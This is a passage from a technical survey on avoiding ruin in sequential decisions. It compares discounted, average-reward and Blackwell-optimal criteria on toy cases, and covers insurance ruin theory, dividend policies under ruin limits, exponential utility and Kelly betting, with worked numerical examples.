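The first term grows without limit, so the policy with the higher average g ranks higher. If two policies have the same g, the one with the higher bias ranks higher. The bias is roughly the agent's total reward minus what it would have earned by receiving g at every step from the start. An agent in case A that idles for n steps before playing Safe has a bias of −n, so a bias-optimal agent plays Safe from the first step.

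Solms (2021) explains in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, can work in the same order. It first improves the average until it can't be improved further, then improves the bias by changing what the agent does in states it passes through and never revisits.

Case C consists of one such state followed by ruin. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if every policy ends in an absorbing state with zero reward, the bias is the expected total reward before the end. The bias is 10,000 for Safe and 1,200 for Risky, so the agent plays Safe.

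| Case | Option | Average reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 1 | 0 |
| A | Risky | 0 | 1,200 |
| B | Decline | 1 | 0 |
| B | Accept | 1.2(1 − p) | 0 |
| C | Safe | 0 | 10,000 |
| C | Risky | 0 | 1,200 |

With this refinement, a high enough wage can again make up for a higher risk of ruin in case C. The expected total is the wage divided by the hazard, so the agent would choose Risky if it paid more than 10 per step. A 20% raise is worth taking only if it increases the hazard by less than 20%, from 0.0001 to less than 0.00012. The absolute refusal in case A therefore depends on Safe being perfectly safe. If Safe had a hazard of one in a trillion, and few real alternatives are safer than that, the agent would switch to Risky for a wage above a billion per step.

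Two policies can also tie on bias. In 1969 Veinott introduced a series of ever stricter criteria called n-discount optimality. A policy with value V* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy and every starting state,

lim (V*(γ) − V(γ))/(1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

With n = −1, only differences in average reward remain in the limit, so this is the plain average criterion. With n = 0, differences in bias also count, and each higher n takes a further, smaller difference into account. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, describe this as comparing the terms of the expansion in lexicographic order. This resembles the lexicographic objective for ruin, except that average reward comes first and the probability of ruin is not a separate term.

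Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with three states, where two routes each collect a total reward of 2 and lead to the same zero-reward end state. The routes tie on average reward and on bias, and only the criterion with n = 1 picks the one that collects its reward sooner. In a problem with N states, no ties that matter remain after n = N − 2. Cases A and C have two states each, so the bias already settles them. The refinements don't change case B, because its only tie is at p = 1/6, where the two options have equal value at every discount factor.

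### Blackwell optimality

A policy that passes all of these tests is Blackwell-optimal, meaning it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why. The discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the curves of two policies either coincide or cross a finite number of times. There are finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last crossing, beyond which their ranking no longer changes.

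They show that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times as γ rises. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now, a reward of 6 after one step followed by a loss of 8 after two, and a third option with smaller delayed amounts. The immediate reward is best for γ below 1/4, the 6 followed by the loss is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the immediate reward is best again above 1/2, although the third option ties with it at exactly 3/4. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 here. A designer who raises γ a few times and sees no change in the best policy therefore can't be sure that it won't change at a higher γ.

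*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to the length of a model's responses. The Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest responses among policies with the highest success rate. A lower discount factor may favour a policy that gives shorter responses but succeeds less often.

In case A the curves cross only once. Solved for γ, the earlier condition for indifference without a penalty is

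γ = b/(b + h).

With the premium b at 0.2, the threshold discount factor is again 0.995 for a hazard of 0.001, and it rises to 0.999995 for a hazard of one in a million. Above the threshold, discounted and average reward lead to the same choice. The threshold approaches 1 as the hazard shrinks, so an agent with any fixed discount factor will accept a small enough hazard forever. In case C, the discounted agent switches to Safe at a γ of about 0.9956.

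### How close to 1 is close enough

Larger problems usually have no simple formula for the last crossing, so researchers derive a discount factor guaranteed to lie beyond it, using only the number of states N, the largest reward W after rewards are scaled to whole numbers, and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. The early bounds were extremely conservative. For case A, the bound from Grand-Clément and Petrik requires γ to be within 10⁻⁴⁵ of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. The bound from Gaubert and colleagues allows a gap of about 10⁻¹².

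Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, reduce the caution a great deal. They work with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ and prove that any rate below

1/(4 · W · M^(N−1) · B)

is low enough, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for N + 1. Multiplying the rewards in case A by five turns them into 5, 6 and 0, so W is 6, M is 1,000, N is 2 and B is 3. The bound is then 1/72,000, or a γ of about 0.999986. The true threshold is h/b, or 1/200. The bound is 360 times stricter than necessary, and it stays 360 times stricter for a hazard of one in a million, since both numbers shrink in proportion to the hazard.

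The factor M^(N−1) is unavoidable in the worst case, and the example that proves it closely resembles case A. Allamigeon and colleagues state the example in terms of costs, but restating it in terms of rewards leaves the threshold unchanged. An agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or collect a reward with a 1/M chance of a mishap. A single mishap is harmless, but N − 1 mishaps in a row lead to a state where the agent loses 1 per step forever. If M is 1,000, the reward is 1 and ruin takes three mishaps in a row, the agent stays safe only if the interest rate is below one in a billion. A system that fails only when several safeguards fail together has this structure.

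Such discount factors are hard to use in practice. The computing time of standard methods grows with 1/(1 − γ), and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that when γ is very close to 1, rounding errors can hide everything except the average and the bias.

### Adding risk aversion

One response to case B is to make the agent averse to risk. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study an average based on exponential utility,

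lim (1/T) · (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θ · total reward over T steps)],

where a negative θ means risk aversion and θ close to 0 gives back the ordinary average. Applied to case B with a negative θ, it changes the answer completely. As T grows, the contribution of the surviving runs to the expectation shrinks to 0 and only the ruined runs remain, so the expectation approaches p. Its logarithm is a fixed number, which vanishes when divided by T. Accepting is therefore worth 0, and the agent refuses every positive p, however slight its aversion. Case C remains a tie at 0.

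In case B with p = 0.1, a risk-neutral agent accepts, but a very slightly risk-averse one declines. By contrast, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*, prove that if the risk-neutral problem has a single best policy, that policy stays optimal under slight risk aversion. Their proof assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which irreversible ruin prevents.

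Risk aversion also weakens the link between discounted and average reward. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral about small amounts, so its best action in the same situation can depend on how many steps have passed. Pitera and Stettner show that a weaker form of Blackwell's result still holds. For each step n, there is a discount factor above which the rule the agent follows at that step would maximise the risk-sensitive average if followed forever. Their theorem assumes that every state can lead directly to every other. Weaker conditions are enough, but they still exclude cases A, B and C, where a ruined agent can never return.

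## Ruin probability and the insurance model

Discounted and average reward account for ruin only through the rewards it cuts off and any penalty the designer adds. Insurance mathematics, by contrast, started by studying ruin directly. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a model of an insurance company's cash flow, and for the next half century the field's central problem was to calculate the probability that such a company ever runs out of money.

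### The Cramér-Lundberg model

The model is also named after Harald Cramér, who republished Lundberg's work in the 1930s. An insurer starts with a surplus of x, collects premiums at a constant rate c, and pays claims of sizes X₁, X₂ and so on at random times. Its surplus at time t is

R(t) = x + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t)),

where N(t) is the number of claims so far. Claims arrive at an average rate of λ, and a claim is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one came (a Poisson process). Claim sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero. The company then closes for good, so a negative surplus is an absorbing state.

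On average, claims cost λE[X] per unit of time. If premiums only match or fall below this amount, ruin is certain, so insurers add a margin called the loading.

With a positive loading, the company may survive forever even though a large enough claim could ruin it at any moment. It is an agent that makes itself safer over time by keeping its premiums. Its surplus tends to grow, and as it does, the hazard falls fast enough to keep the total probability of ruin below 1.

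### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg found an upper bound for the ruin probability ψ(x) of a company with starting surplus x. The following proof is a special case of one in *Asymptotic Ruin Probabilities and Optimal Investment* (Gaier, Grandits and Schachermayer), where the company can also buy shares.

Take the quantity e^(−rR(t)) for some positive r. It is close to 0 when the surplus is large and greater than 1 when the surplus is negative. Over a time t, premiums multiply its expected value by e^(−rct), and claims multiply it by e^(λh(r)t), where h(r) = E[e^(rX)] − 1. The two effects cancel if

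λh(r) = cr.

The positive solution of this equation is the adjustment coefficient, ν. With r = ν, the expected value of the quantity never changes, so it stays at its starting value of e^(−νx). Now stop the clock if ruin occurs. At that moment the quantity is at least 1, and in all other cases it is at least 0. Its expected value therefore cannot be less than the probability of ruin:

ψ(x) ≤ e^(−νx).

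Suppose one claim arrives per unit of time on average, claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the loading is 20%, so c = 1.2. Then h(r) = r/(1 − r), and solving the equation gives ν = 1/6. For a starting surplus of 10, the upper bound on the probability of ruin is 19%.

In this example the exact answer is also available. An exponential distribution has no memory, so the amount by which the fatal claim exceeds the remaining surplus is again exponential with mean 1. The average value of e^(−νR) at ruin is then 1/(1 − ν), or 1.2, while companies that survive contribute nothing because their surplus grows without limit. Dividing by 1.2 turns the bound into an equation, which agrees with the formula given by Gerber, in *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*:

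ψ(x) = e^(−x/6)/1.2.

| Starting surplus | Ruin probability, 20% loading | Ruin probability, 40% loading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 16% | 4.1% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.00004% |

At a loading of 20%, each additional 14 units of surplus divides the ruin probability by ten. A moderate reserve therefore makes ruin very unlikely, even over an unlimited future.

### Heavy-tailed claims

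The proof works only if E[e^(rX)] is finite for some positive r, so the probability of a very large claim must fall at least exponentially with its size. In heavy-tailed distributions, this probability falls more slowly and the expectation is infinite at every positive r, so the equation has no positive solution and there is no adjustment coefficient.

*Asymptotic and numerical analysis of the optimal investment strategy for an insurer* (Emms and Haberman, 2005) gives the result that replaces the bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. When the surplus x is large, the ruin probability is proportional to the integrated tail, which is the area under P(X > y) beyond y = x, where X is the claim size. If the mean claim is 1 and the loading is ρ, the constant of proportionality is 1/ρ.

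Suppose a claim exceeds y with probability 1/(1 + y)². The mean is still 1, so a company with a 20% loading charges the same premium as before. The integrated tail is 1/(1 + x), and the ruin probability is roughly 5/(1 + x) for a large surplus x. A company with a surplus of 500 has about a 1% chance of ruin, compared with about 5 × 10⁻³⁷ if claims were exponential. To divide the risk by ten, the company now needs about ten times the surplus, whereas with exponential claims it needed only about 14 more units.

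When claim sizes have light tails, a company usually fails after a run of claims that are somewhat more frequent and larger than expected. With heavy tails, a single enormous claim can ruin a company that was doing well, so a long record of growth is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Minimising the ruin probability

An agent whose only objective is to minimise the ruin probability over an unlimited run never plays Risky in case A and declines every positive p in case B. The size of the gain makes no difference because reward does not enter the objective. The agent would choose Safe even if Safe's reward were a thousandth as large. In case C every policy has a ruin probability of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it was under average reward before the tie-breaking rules.

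A finite horizon breaks the tie in favour of Safe. However, a horizon of 1,000 steps ignores ruin at step 1,001, so an action that makes ruin certain at that step appears to carry no risk.

Minimising ruin does not always mean avoiding gambles. Gaier and colleagues study an insurer that can put money into shares with an average return of a and a volatility of b, while its other money earns no interest. Its adjustment coefficient becomes the solution of

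λh(r) = cr + a²/(2b²),

which is larger than before, so the bound on ruin is lower. In their example, claims average 10, premiums are 15, the shares return 6% and the volatility is 15%. The coefficient rises from 0.033 to 0.041. For a company with a reserve of 100, this lowers the bound from 3.6% to 1.7%. The extra risk makes the company safer because the return on the shares helps it to build up its reserve.

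The strategy behind this result holds a fixed amount in shares, a/(rb²), which is about 65 in the example, even for a company with a reserve of 10 million. Gaier and colleagues prove that, for large reserves, any strategy that stays different from this one does exponentially worse. They conclude that minimising the ruin probability is an extremely conservative criterion, especially for rich companies, and suggest limiting that probability while maximising something else, such as dividends.

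The weakness of minimising the probability of ruin alone is clearest in the case of dividends. Any payment to the owners reduces the surplus and so raises the probability of ruin. A company that minimises this probability therefore never pays a dividend, however rich it becomes.

Suppose a company's surplus follows a random walk that starts at 5 and, at each step, rises by 1 with probability 0.6 or falls by 1 with probability 0.4. The company is ruined if the surplus reaches 0. Let a be the probability that the surplus ever falls one unit below its present level. Either it falls at once, or it rises and later has to fall two units, so a = 0.4 + 0.6a², which gives a = 2/3. Ruin requires five such drops, so its probability is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. This is the lowest possible ruin probability, and it assumes that the company never pays its owners anything.

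### De Finetti's dividend problem

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that the company instead maximise the expected discounted dividends it pays before ruin. Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu, in *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, call this a drastic departure from classical risk theory. One reason for the change is that no real company lets its surplus grow without limit.

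De Finetti proved that in a random walk the best policy is a barrier strategy, which pays out everything above a fixed level and nothing below it. A later survey by Christian Hipp, *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020), gives a simple way to find the level. Let w be a function that satisfies

w(s) = γ(0.6 w(s + 1) + 0.4 w(s − 1)), with w(0) = 0.

The best barrier is the s at which w(s + 1) − w(s) is smallest. For the walk above, with γ = 0.99, this barrier is 9. The expected discounted dividends from a start at 5 are w(5)/(w(10) − w(9)), or about 15.1.

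Ruin is certain under this policy. The surplus never exceeds 9, so nine losses in a row always ruin the company. The chance of nine straight losses is about one in 3,800, so the chance of ruin within the next nine steps never falls below that. The company survives for 476 steps on average.

A more patient owner sets a higher barrier. At γ = 0.999 the best level is 21 and the average lifetime is about 65,000 steps, but ruin is still certain. In case A, the same change in γ removed the risk, because Safe paid a wage without any hazard. The insurer can pay its owners only by giving up some of its protection. For any fixed discount factor, once the surplus is high enough, one more payment adds so little risk that it is worth making.

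Maximizing long-run average reward leads to a different policy. A fixed barrier gives an average of 0, since ruin eventually ends the payments. But the company can raise the barrier in proportion to the logarithm of time. If the proportion is large enough, the chances of ruin at each step add up to a finite total, and the company holds back a negligible amount per step. By first building up a large surplus, it can bring its overall probability of ruin as close to 13% as it likes and still pay out 0.2 per step in the long run if it survives.

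A result from Albrecher and colleagues shows how little certain ruin affects a discounted objective. They model the surplus as a continuous random motion with average growth μ and discount at a rate δ. In the classical version of this model, a company whose surplus is at the optimal dividend barrier is worth μ/δ. A guaranteed income of μ forever would be worth the same, even though the company's owners have to leave capital in the business and will eventually lose the business.

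### Dividends under a limit on ruin

The economist Karl Borch wrote in 1963 that a manager who runs an insurer strictly as a business maximises dividends, while one who cares about the security of policyholders also considers ruin. He thought it hard to specify how to balance dividends against the risk of ruin. *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in a Discrete Model* (Hipp, 2018) addresses this problem by maximising discounted dividends over all strategies whose ruin probability, over an infinite time horizon, is at most α.

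The surplus alone no longer tells the company what to do. It also has to know how much of its allowance α is left. If it pays no dividend at the current step, the allowance changes to β₁ after a gain and β₂ after a loss, and these must satisfy

pβ₁ + qβ₂ = α,

where p and q are the probabilities of a gain and a loss. The company chooses the split that gives the highest expected value. Its allowance falls after gains and rises after losses, since a company that has just lost money is in more danger whatever it does.

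In Case A, suppose that an agent with γ = 0.99 may accept a total ruin probability of 10%. The first Risky step has a 0.1% chance of ruin, so if the agent survives, its remaining allowance β has to satisfy 0.001 + 0.999β = 0.1, which gives β = 9.91%. The agent can play Risky for 105 steps in all and then has to play Safe forever. This policy is worth 106.3, compared with 100 for always playing Safe and 109.2 for always playing Risky. A limit on total ruin probability can make the agent stop after a set number of risky steps, which no discounted penalty could do.

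In case B, an agent with this limit refuses any p above 10%, no matter how high the wage, but an agent with only a finite penalty for ruin accepts if the wage is high enough. In case C, no policy keeps the probability of ruin below 100% unless the horizon is finite.

The limit works only if the agent keeps track of how much of its allowance it has already used. If it recalculates its plan at every step with a fresh 10% allowance, it plays Risky forever in case A. An insurer that does the same keeps its barrier at the level for a full allowance, so its surplus stays bounded and ruin is certain. Taleb and colleagues warn against this pattern of reasoning.

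Hipp's main example is a walk with p = 0.7, a discount factor of 1/1.03 and a starting surplus of 4, where ruin means falling below zero. If the company never pays a dividend, its ruin probability is 1.4%. Without a limit on ruin, the best policy has an expected value of 13.1 and makes ruin certain. Limiting the ruin probability to 20% lowers the value to about 12.8. Hipp calls the constraint "rather cheap", since an 80% chance of surviving forever costs the owners 2% of the company's value. Most of the ruin that the limit prevents would have come late, when discounting makes the lost dividends almost worthless.

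The company raises its barrier over time to stay within the limit, because any fixed barrier, however high, would make ruin certain. In one policy from *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models*, the company pays 13 dividends at a barrier of 4, then 19 at 5, 13 at 6, and so on upwards.

The calculations are difficult because the objective discounts the future but the limit on ruin does not. The 2020 survey corrects one of the values in the 2018 paper, 12.91, because the policy behind it had a ruin probability above 20%.

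*Company Value with Ruin Constraint in Lundberg Models* (Hipp, 2018) extends the method to the insurance model, with exponential claims of mean 1, a premium rate of 2 and a discount rate of 3%. With a starting surplus of 2, the company has an 18% risk of ruin even if it pays no dividends, and the limit is again 20%. The best barriers start at about 12 and rise by about 0.12 after each period of dividend payments, for a total value of 20.15. A simpler policy, in which the barrier rises steadily with time regardless of how the company fares, reaches only 17.30.

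Penalizing the company by L times its ruin probability, without discounting the penalty, might avoid the need to track the allowance. In the walk with p = 0.7, Hipp finds that this also produces a barrier that rises over time, because dividends lose weight relative to the penalty. But no value of L gives a ruin probability of exactly 20%. The probability is 20.15% at L = 2.93 and 19.98% at L = 2.94. In case A, the same kind of penalty makes the agent play Risky at first and then switch permanently to Safe, because the extra reward also loses weight relative to the penalty. With L = 35.3, the agent switches after 105 steps, as it does under the 10% limit.

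### Penalties and capital injections

A discounted penalty at ruin is easier to handle because the dividends and the penalty shrink at the same rate, so the surplus alone determines the policy. It also has much less effect. In the walk with p = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 raises the best barrier from 9 to 14 and the average lifetime from 476 steps to about 3,800. A penalty of 1,000 raises the barrier to 18. The barrier is finite for any finite penalty, so ruin remains certain.

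In case A, a large enough penalty could prevent ruin because Risky has a fixed hazard. But an insurer can make its hazard as small as it likes by holding a larger surplus, so for any penalty, some surplus is large enough that the expected loss from ruin is smaller than the value of a dividend paid now.

Another way to avoid ruin is to let the owners put money back in. In 2008 Løkka and Zervos studied a company that can choose to raise new capital at a cost. They found that the best policy is either to rescue the company every time its surplus reaches zero or never to rescue it.

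*A New Perspective on the Løkka-Zervos Dichotomy for Absolutely Continuous Dividend Strategies* (Mastromonaco, Fendri and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for ruin and a cap on how fast the company can pay dividends. The cap rises with the surplus. When the surplus reaches zero, the owners rescue the company if its value there with all future rescues exceeds the negative of the penalty. This comparison is the same each time, so they do not rescue the company once and abandon it later.

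In one example the penalty is 1, and rescue is worthwhile if each unit of new capital costs the owners less than about 2.84. In another, new capital costs 3 per unit, and the owners rescue the company only if the penalty exceeds about 1.13. A small change in either number can therefore switch the company from certain ruin to permanent survival. In other cases, the best policy is to pay out money as fast as possible until the company fails, however cheap new capital is. The example given has a volatile income, a high discount rate and a penalty of only 0.5.

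If a rescue is always available, an empty account is no longer an absorbing state. Companies with solvent owners have this option, but a species or a patient does not.

Real companies can also fail before their money runs out, or carry on for a while afterwards. In Albrecher and colleagues' model, a company with a negative surplus can keep operating, but it faces a hazard of closure that depends on how far the surplus is below zero. They call the negative surplus "ruin" and the closure "bankruptcy", but only the closure is ruin in the sense used here. The hazard and the discount rate appear in their equations only as a sum. This is the continuous version of the result for case A, where a hazard had the same effect as a lower discount factor.

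*Outrunning the Omega Clock* (Bodnariu, Engler and Rodosthenous, 2026) uses the same equivalence for a company that fails either when its surplus reaches zero or after it has spent too much total time below a distress threshold. Below the threshold, the extra hazard acts as a higher discount rate. A higher discount rate makes the company pay dividends sooner in the classical problem, but here it can make the company wait, because a larger surplus lifts it above the threshold, where the extra hazard no longer applies.

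For some intermediate thresholds, the best policy has two separate ranges of surplus in which the company pays dividends and two in which it waits. A company just short of safety saves to get there, but if its surplus falls further, it pays out a lump sum and stops trying. A higher hazard can thus make an agent either more careful or less careful, depending on whether safety is within reach.

### Exponential utility

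Lundberg's proof rests on the quantity e^(−νR), and this links it to a theory of choice that does not mention ruin at all. Exponential utility values a wealth of x at

u(x) = −e^(−θx),

where θ measures the aversion to risk. Adding a fixed amount to wealth multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so an agent with this utility function judges a gamble of a given size in the same way whether it is rich or poor. The adjustment coefficient ν is the value of θ at which the insurer's business leaves its expected utility unchanged.

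Gerber starts from the utility function instead. He imagines a company that always sets its premiums so that its expected utility stays constant, and asks when it can survive. Under mild conditions, its ruin probability is below 1 if and only if its utility function has an upper limit. Exponential utility meets this condition because it never rises above 0. A company whose utility is proportional to its money is certain to be ruined, because it charges only the expected cost of the claims, with no loading. Gerber adds that in many cases where ruin is certain, the expected time to ruin is infinite, which weakens this argument for bounded utility.

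In 1965 Thomas Ferguson conjectured that maximising the exponential utility of final wealth is closely related to minimising the probability of ruin. Browne proved a version of the conjecture in 1995, in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*. In his model, a company has a randomly fluctuating income that it cannot control, and it decides only how much to invest in a risky share. If money outside the share earns no interest, the policy that minimises the probability of ruin also maximises the exponential utility of wealth at any fixed final date.

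The equivalence holds for only one degree of risk aversion. *An optimal investment strategy with maximal risk aversion and its ruin probability* (Fernández, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2008) derives the investment that maximises exponential utility in the Cramér-Lundberg model. Without interest, it is a constant amount, a/(θσ²), where a is the average return on the share, σ is its volatility and θ is the degree of risk aversion. If θ equals the improved adjustment coefficient of Gaier and colleagues, this strategy is the same as theirs, a holding of about 65 in the earlier example. If θ were half as large, the company would hold twice as much in shares, which would maximise its utility but no longer give the best bound on ruin.

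Browne also showed that the conjecture is false when there is a positive risk-free interest rate. A company that minimises its probability of ruin then adjusts its investment to its surplus. With Emms and Haberman's figures for Browne's model, and a share whose price is independent of the company's other income, the best holding of the share falls from 2.9 at a surplus of zero to 0.43 at a surplus of 100. A company with a large surplus can live on its interest, so it has little need for the share's extra return.

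Under exponential utility the surplus still makes no difference. Fernández and colleagues find that the best holding is now

(a − η)/(θσ²) · e^(−η(T − t)),

where η is the interest rate and T − t is the time left until the final date. At 4% interest, a company with 25 years to go invests about 37% of what it will invest at the end. The reason is that any gain or loss made early has time to earn interest, so a given investment leads to a larger gamble on final wealth. The ruin minimiser therefore responds to how much money it has and the utility maximiser to how much time is left, and neither invests more as it grows richer. That would suit few investors or gamblers, whose gains and losses usually scale with their wealth, and who are more likely to limit the chance of losing a given fraction of it.

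## Logarithmic utility and the Kelly criterion

Logarithmic utility suits an agent whose gains and losses scale with its wealth. It assigns wealth x a utility of ln x, so doubling wealth adds the same utility at any level, and the agent risks the same fraction of its wealth whether it is rich or poor. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the function in 1738 to describe what money is worth to its owner. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) arrived at it without any theory of value, by asking how fast a gambler's capital could grow if he received results early over an unreliable wire.

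### The stake for a repeated wager

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money, as often as he likes, on an event with probability 0.6. Every unit he stakes earns 0.2 on average, so to maximise his expected wealth he has to stake everything in every round. After ten rounds his expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2 times what he started with. But a single loss leaves him with nothing, and he wins all ten rounds only 0.6% of the time. All of the expected value comes from those cases, in which he ends up with 1,024 times his starting wealth.

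Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that a gambler who instead minimises the probability of ruin would make the smallest bet allowed in each round, which also minimises his expected gain.

Kelly has the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of his current wealth. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, with one term per round. Over a long run the share of wins settles at 0.6, so the growth rate settles at

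g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of his wealth. His growth rate is then about 2% per round, so his wealth doubles roughly every 34 rounds. For any even-money bet won with probability p and lost with probability q, the best fraction is p − q. If a win pays b units per unit staked, the best fraction is (bp − q)/b.

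The derivation depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly contrasts him with a gambler who may bet only one dollar each week and may not reinvest what he wins. This second gambler should maximise his expected gain by putting the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return, because his results add up instead of multiplying. The rewards in cases A, B and C also add up, so anyone who applies the logarithm to them is making a judgement about value, as Bernoulli did, and can't use the growth rate to justify it.

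### Breiman's theorems

Kelly proved only that his gambler overtakes others who also bet fixed fractions of their capital. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman compared Kelly's strategy with every other, including those that change with time or with past results.

The ratio of a rival's wealth to that of a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth converges, with probability 1, to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival never goes broke but his shortfalls in expected growth add up to infinity, the ratio goes to zero. A rival who deviates from the gambler's strategy for only a few rounds falls behind by a finite factor.

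The other theorem concerns the time needed to reach a distant goal. As the goal gets further away, the rival's expected delay approaches his total shortfall in expected growth divided by the best growth rate. In the wager above, staking 40% instead of 20% in one round lowers that round's expected growth from 0.0201 to −0.0024, which delays reaching a distant goal by 1.1 rounds on average. Staking everything in even one round makes the expected delay infinite.

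Both theorems are about the long run. Another strategy can reach a nearby goal sooner, although Breiman shows that its advantage never exceeds a fixed number of rounds. A gambler with one round left and half the money he needs should stake everything if he cares only about reaching his target. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that long-run dominance does not make Kelly betting right for people whose utility functions are not logarithmic.

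The Kelly gambler never stakes everything because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of reaching zero makes the expected logarithm minus infinity, and no prize can make up for it. Logarithmic utility therefore acts as an infinite penalty on ruin, without the designer having to add one.

This protection is weak, however. At even money, staking a fraction p − q of wealth leaves 2q in reserve. A gambler whose chance of losing each bet is one in a million therefore keeps back only two millionths of his wealth, and he loses the rest the first time he loses a bet.

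When money has a smallest unit, the gambler may be unable to keep even this reserve. Thorp argues that the chance of literal ruin is negligible if the minimum bet is small compared with the starting capital. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, has the gambler round his bets down, so that at worst he is left with one unit and stops betting, which is still an absorbing state.

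### Losses short of ruin

When bets are small and frequent, we can treat wealth as moving continuously. A gambler who always stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount then has a growth rate of c(2 − c) times the maximum. His wealth falls to a fraction x of its starting value at some time with probability

x^(2/c − 1),

as long as c is below 2.

| Stake, relative to Kelly | Growth, relative to the maximum | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving |
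|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the gambler has a 50% chance of ever falling to half his starting wealth and a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth. Half Kelly cuts these chances to 12.5% and 0.1% but reduces growth by only a quarter, because growth changes little near its maximum. Ziemba reports the same chances of doubling before halving for a blackjack player who wins 51% of hands.

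These figures measure losses from the starting level. Losses from a later peak can be much worse. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, consider an even-money bet won 99% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of the gambler's wealth. Over 252 bets, roughly a year of trading days, he has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss takes 98% of his wealth. Six wins in a row more than restore it, so the loss hardly matters to his growth rate. But recovering this way assumes that he can keep betting with a fiftieth of what he had, which a company with debts may be unable to do.

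A gambler can lose heavily even over a long series of favourable bets. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. His chance of winning ranges from 57% at even money to 19% at odds of five to one. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was 17,269 at full Kelly and 8,043 at half Kelly. Full Kelly multiplied the starting wealth more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, and half Kelly did so in one. But 130 of the full Kelly runs ended at or below the starting wealth, compared with 46 at half Kelly. The worst full Kelly run ended with 18, a loss of more than 98%, and the worst half Kelly run ended with 145.

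Ziemba counts the Kelly strategy's high median and the short time it takes to reach large goals among its good properties. He considers the size of its bets the main drawback. In his example, an investment at least doubles with probability 0.80, breaks even with probability 0.19 and loses everything with probability 0.01. The Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth. The investor who found this opportunity staked 10%, and Ziemba thinks it was right to stake far less than 97.5%, partly because the probabilities might have been wrong.

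His opposite example is a lottery in which unpopular numbers give the buyer an edge of 82.7%. The Kelly gambler buys only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth, because nearly all of them will lose. Logarithmic utility thus leads to tiny stakes when losses are common and enormous stakes when they are rare, as they are for an agent that takes a small risk of disaster.

### Staking too much

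The growth rate is negative above a critical fraction, which for the wager with probability 0.6 is about 39%, close to twice the Kelly stake. A gambler who stakes 40% increases his expected wealth by 8% per round, but his actual wealth tends to zero with probability 1. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with discovering the critical fraction. Thorp extends the word "ruin" to cover this slow decline, since a gambler who bets fixed fractions never reaches exactly zero.

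A gambler who slightly overestimates his odds can stake more than the critical fraction, above which his wealth eventually drifts towards zero. In Thorp's example, the gambler wins with probability 0.53, the Kelly stake is 6% of his wealth and the critical fraction is just under 12%. If he thinks the probability is 0.56, he stakes 12%, which exceeds the critical fraction. If he underestimates the probability by the same amount, he believes the bet is fair and stakes nothing, so he keeps his money but it doesn't grow.

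Halving the calculated stake protects against error as well as bad luck. A gambler who thinks his edge is twice its true size, but stakes half of what he calculates, bets the true Kelly stake. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, cite a finding that for an investor with logarithmic utility, errors in estimated average returns do about a hundred times as much damage as errors in estimated covariances (how investments move together). They warn that such investors must estimate averages well to survive.

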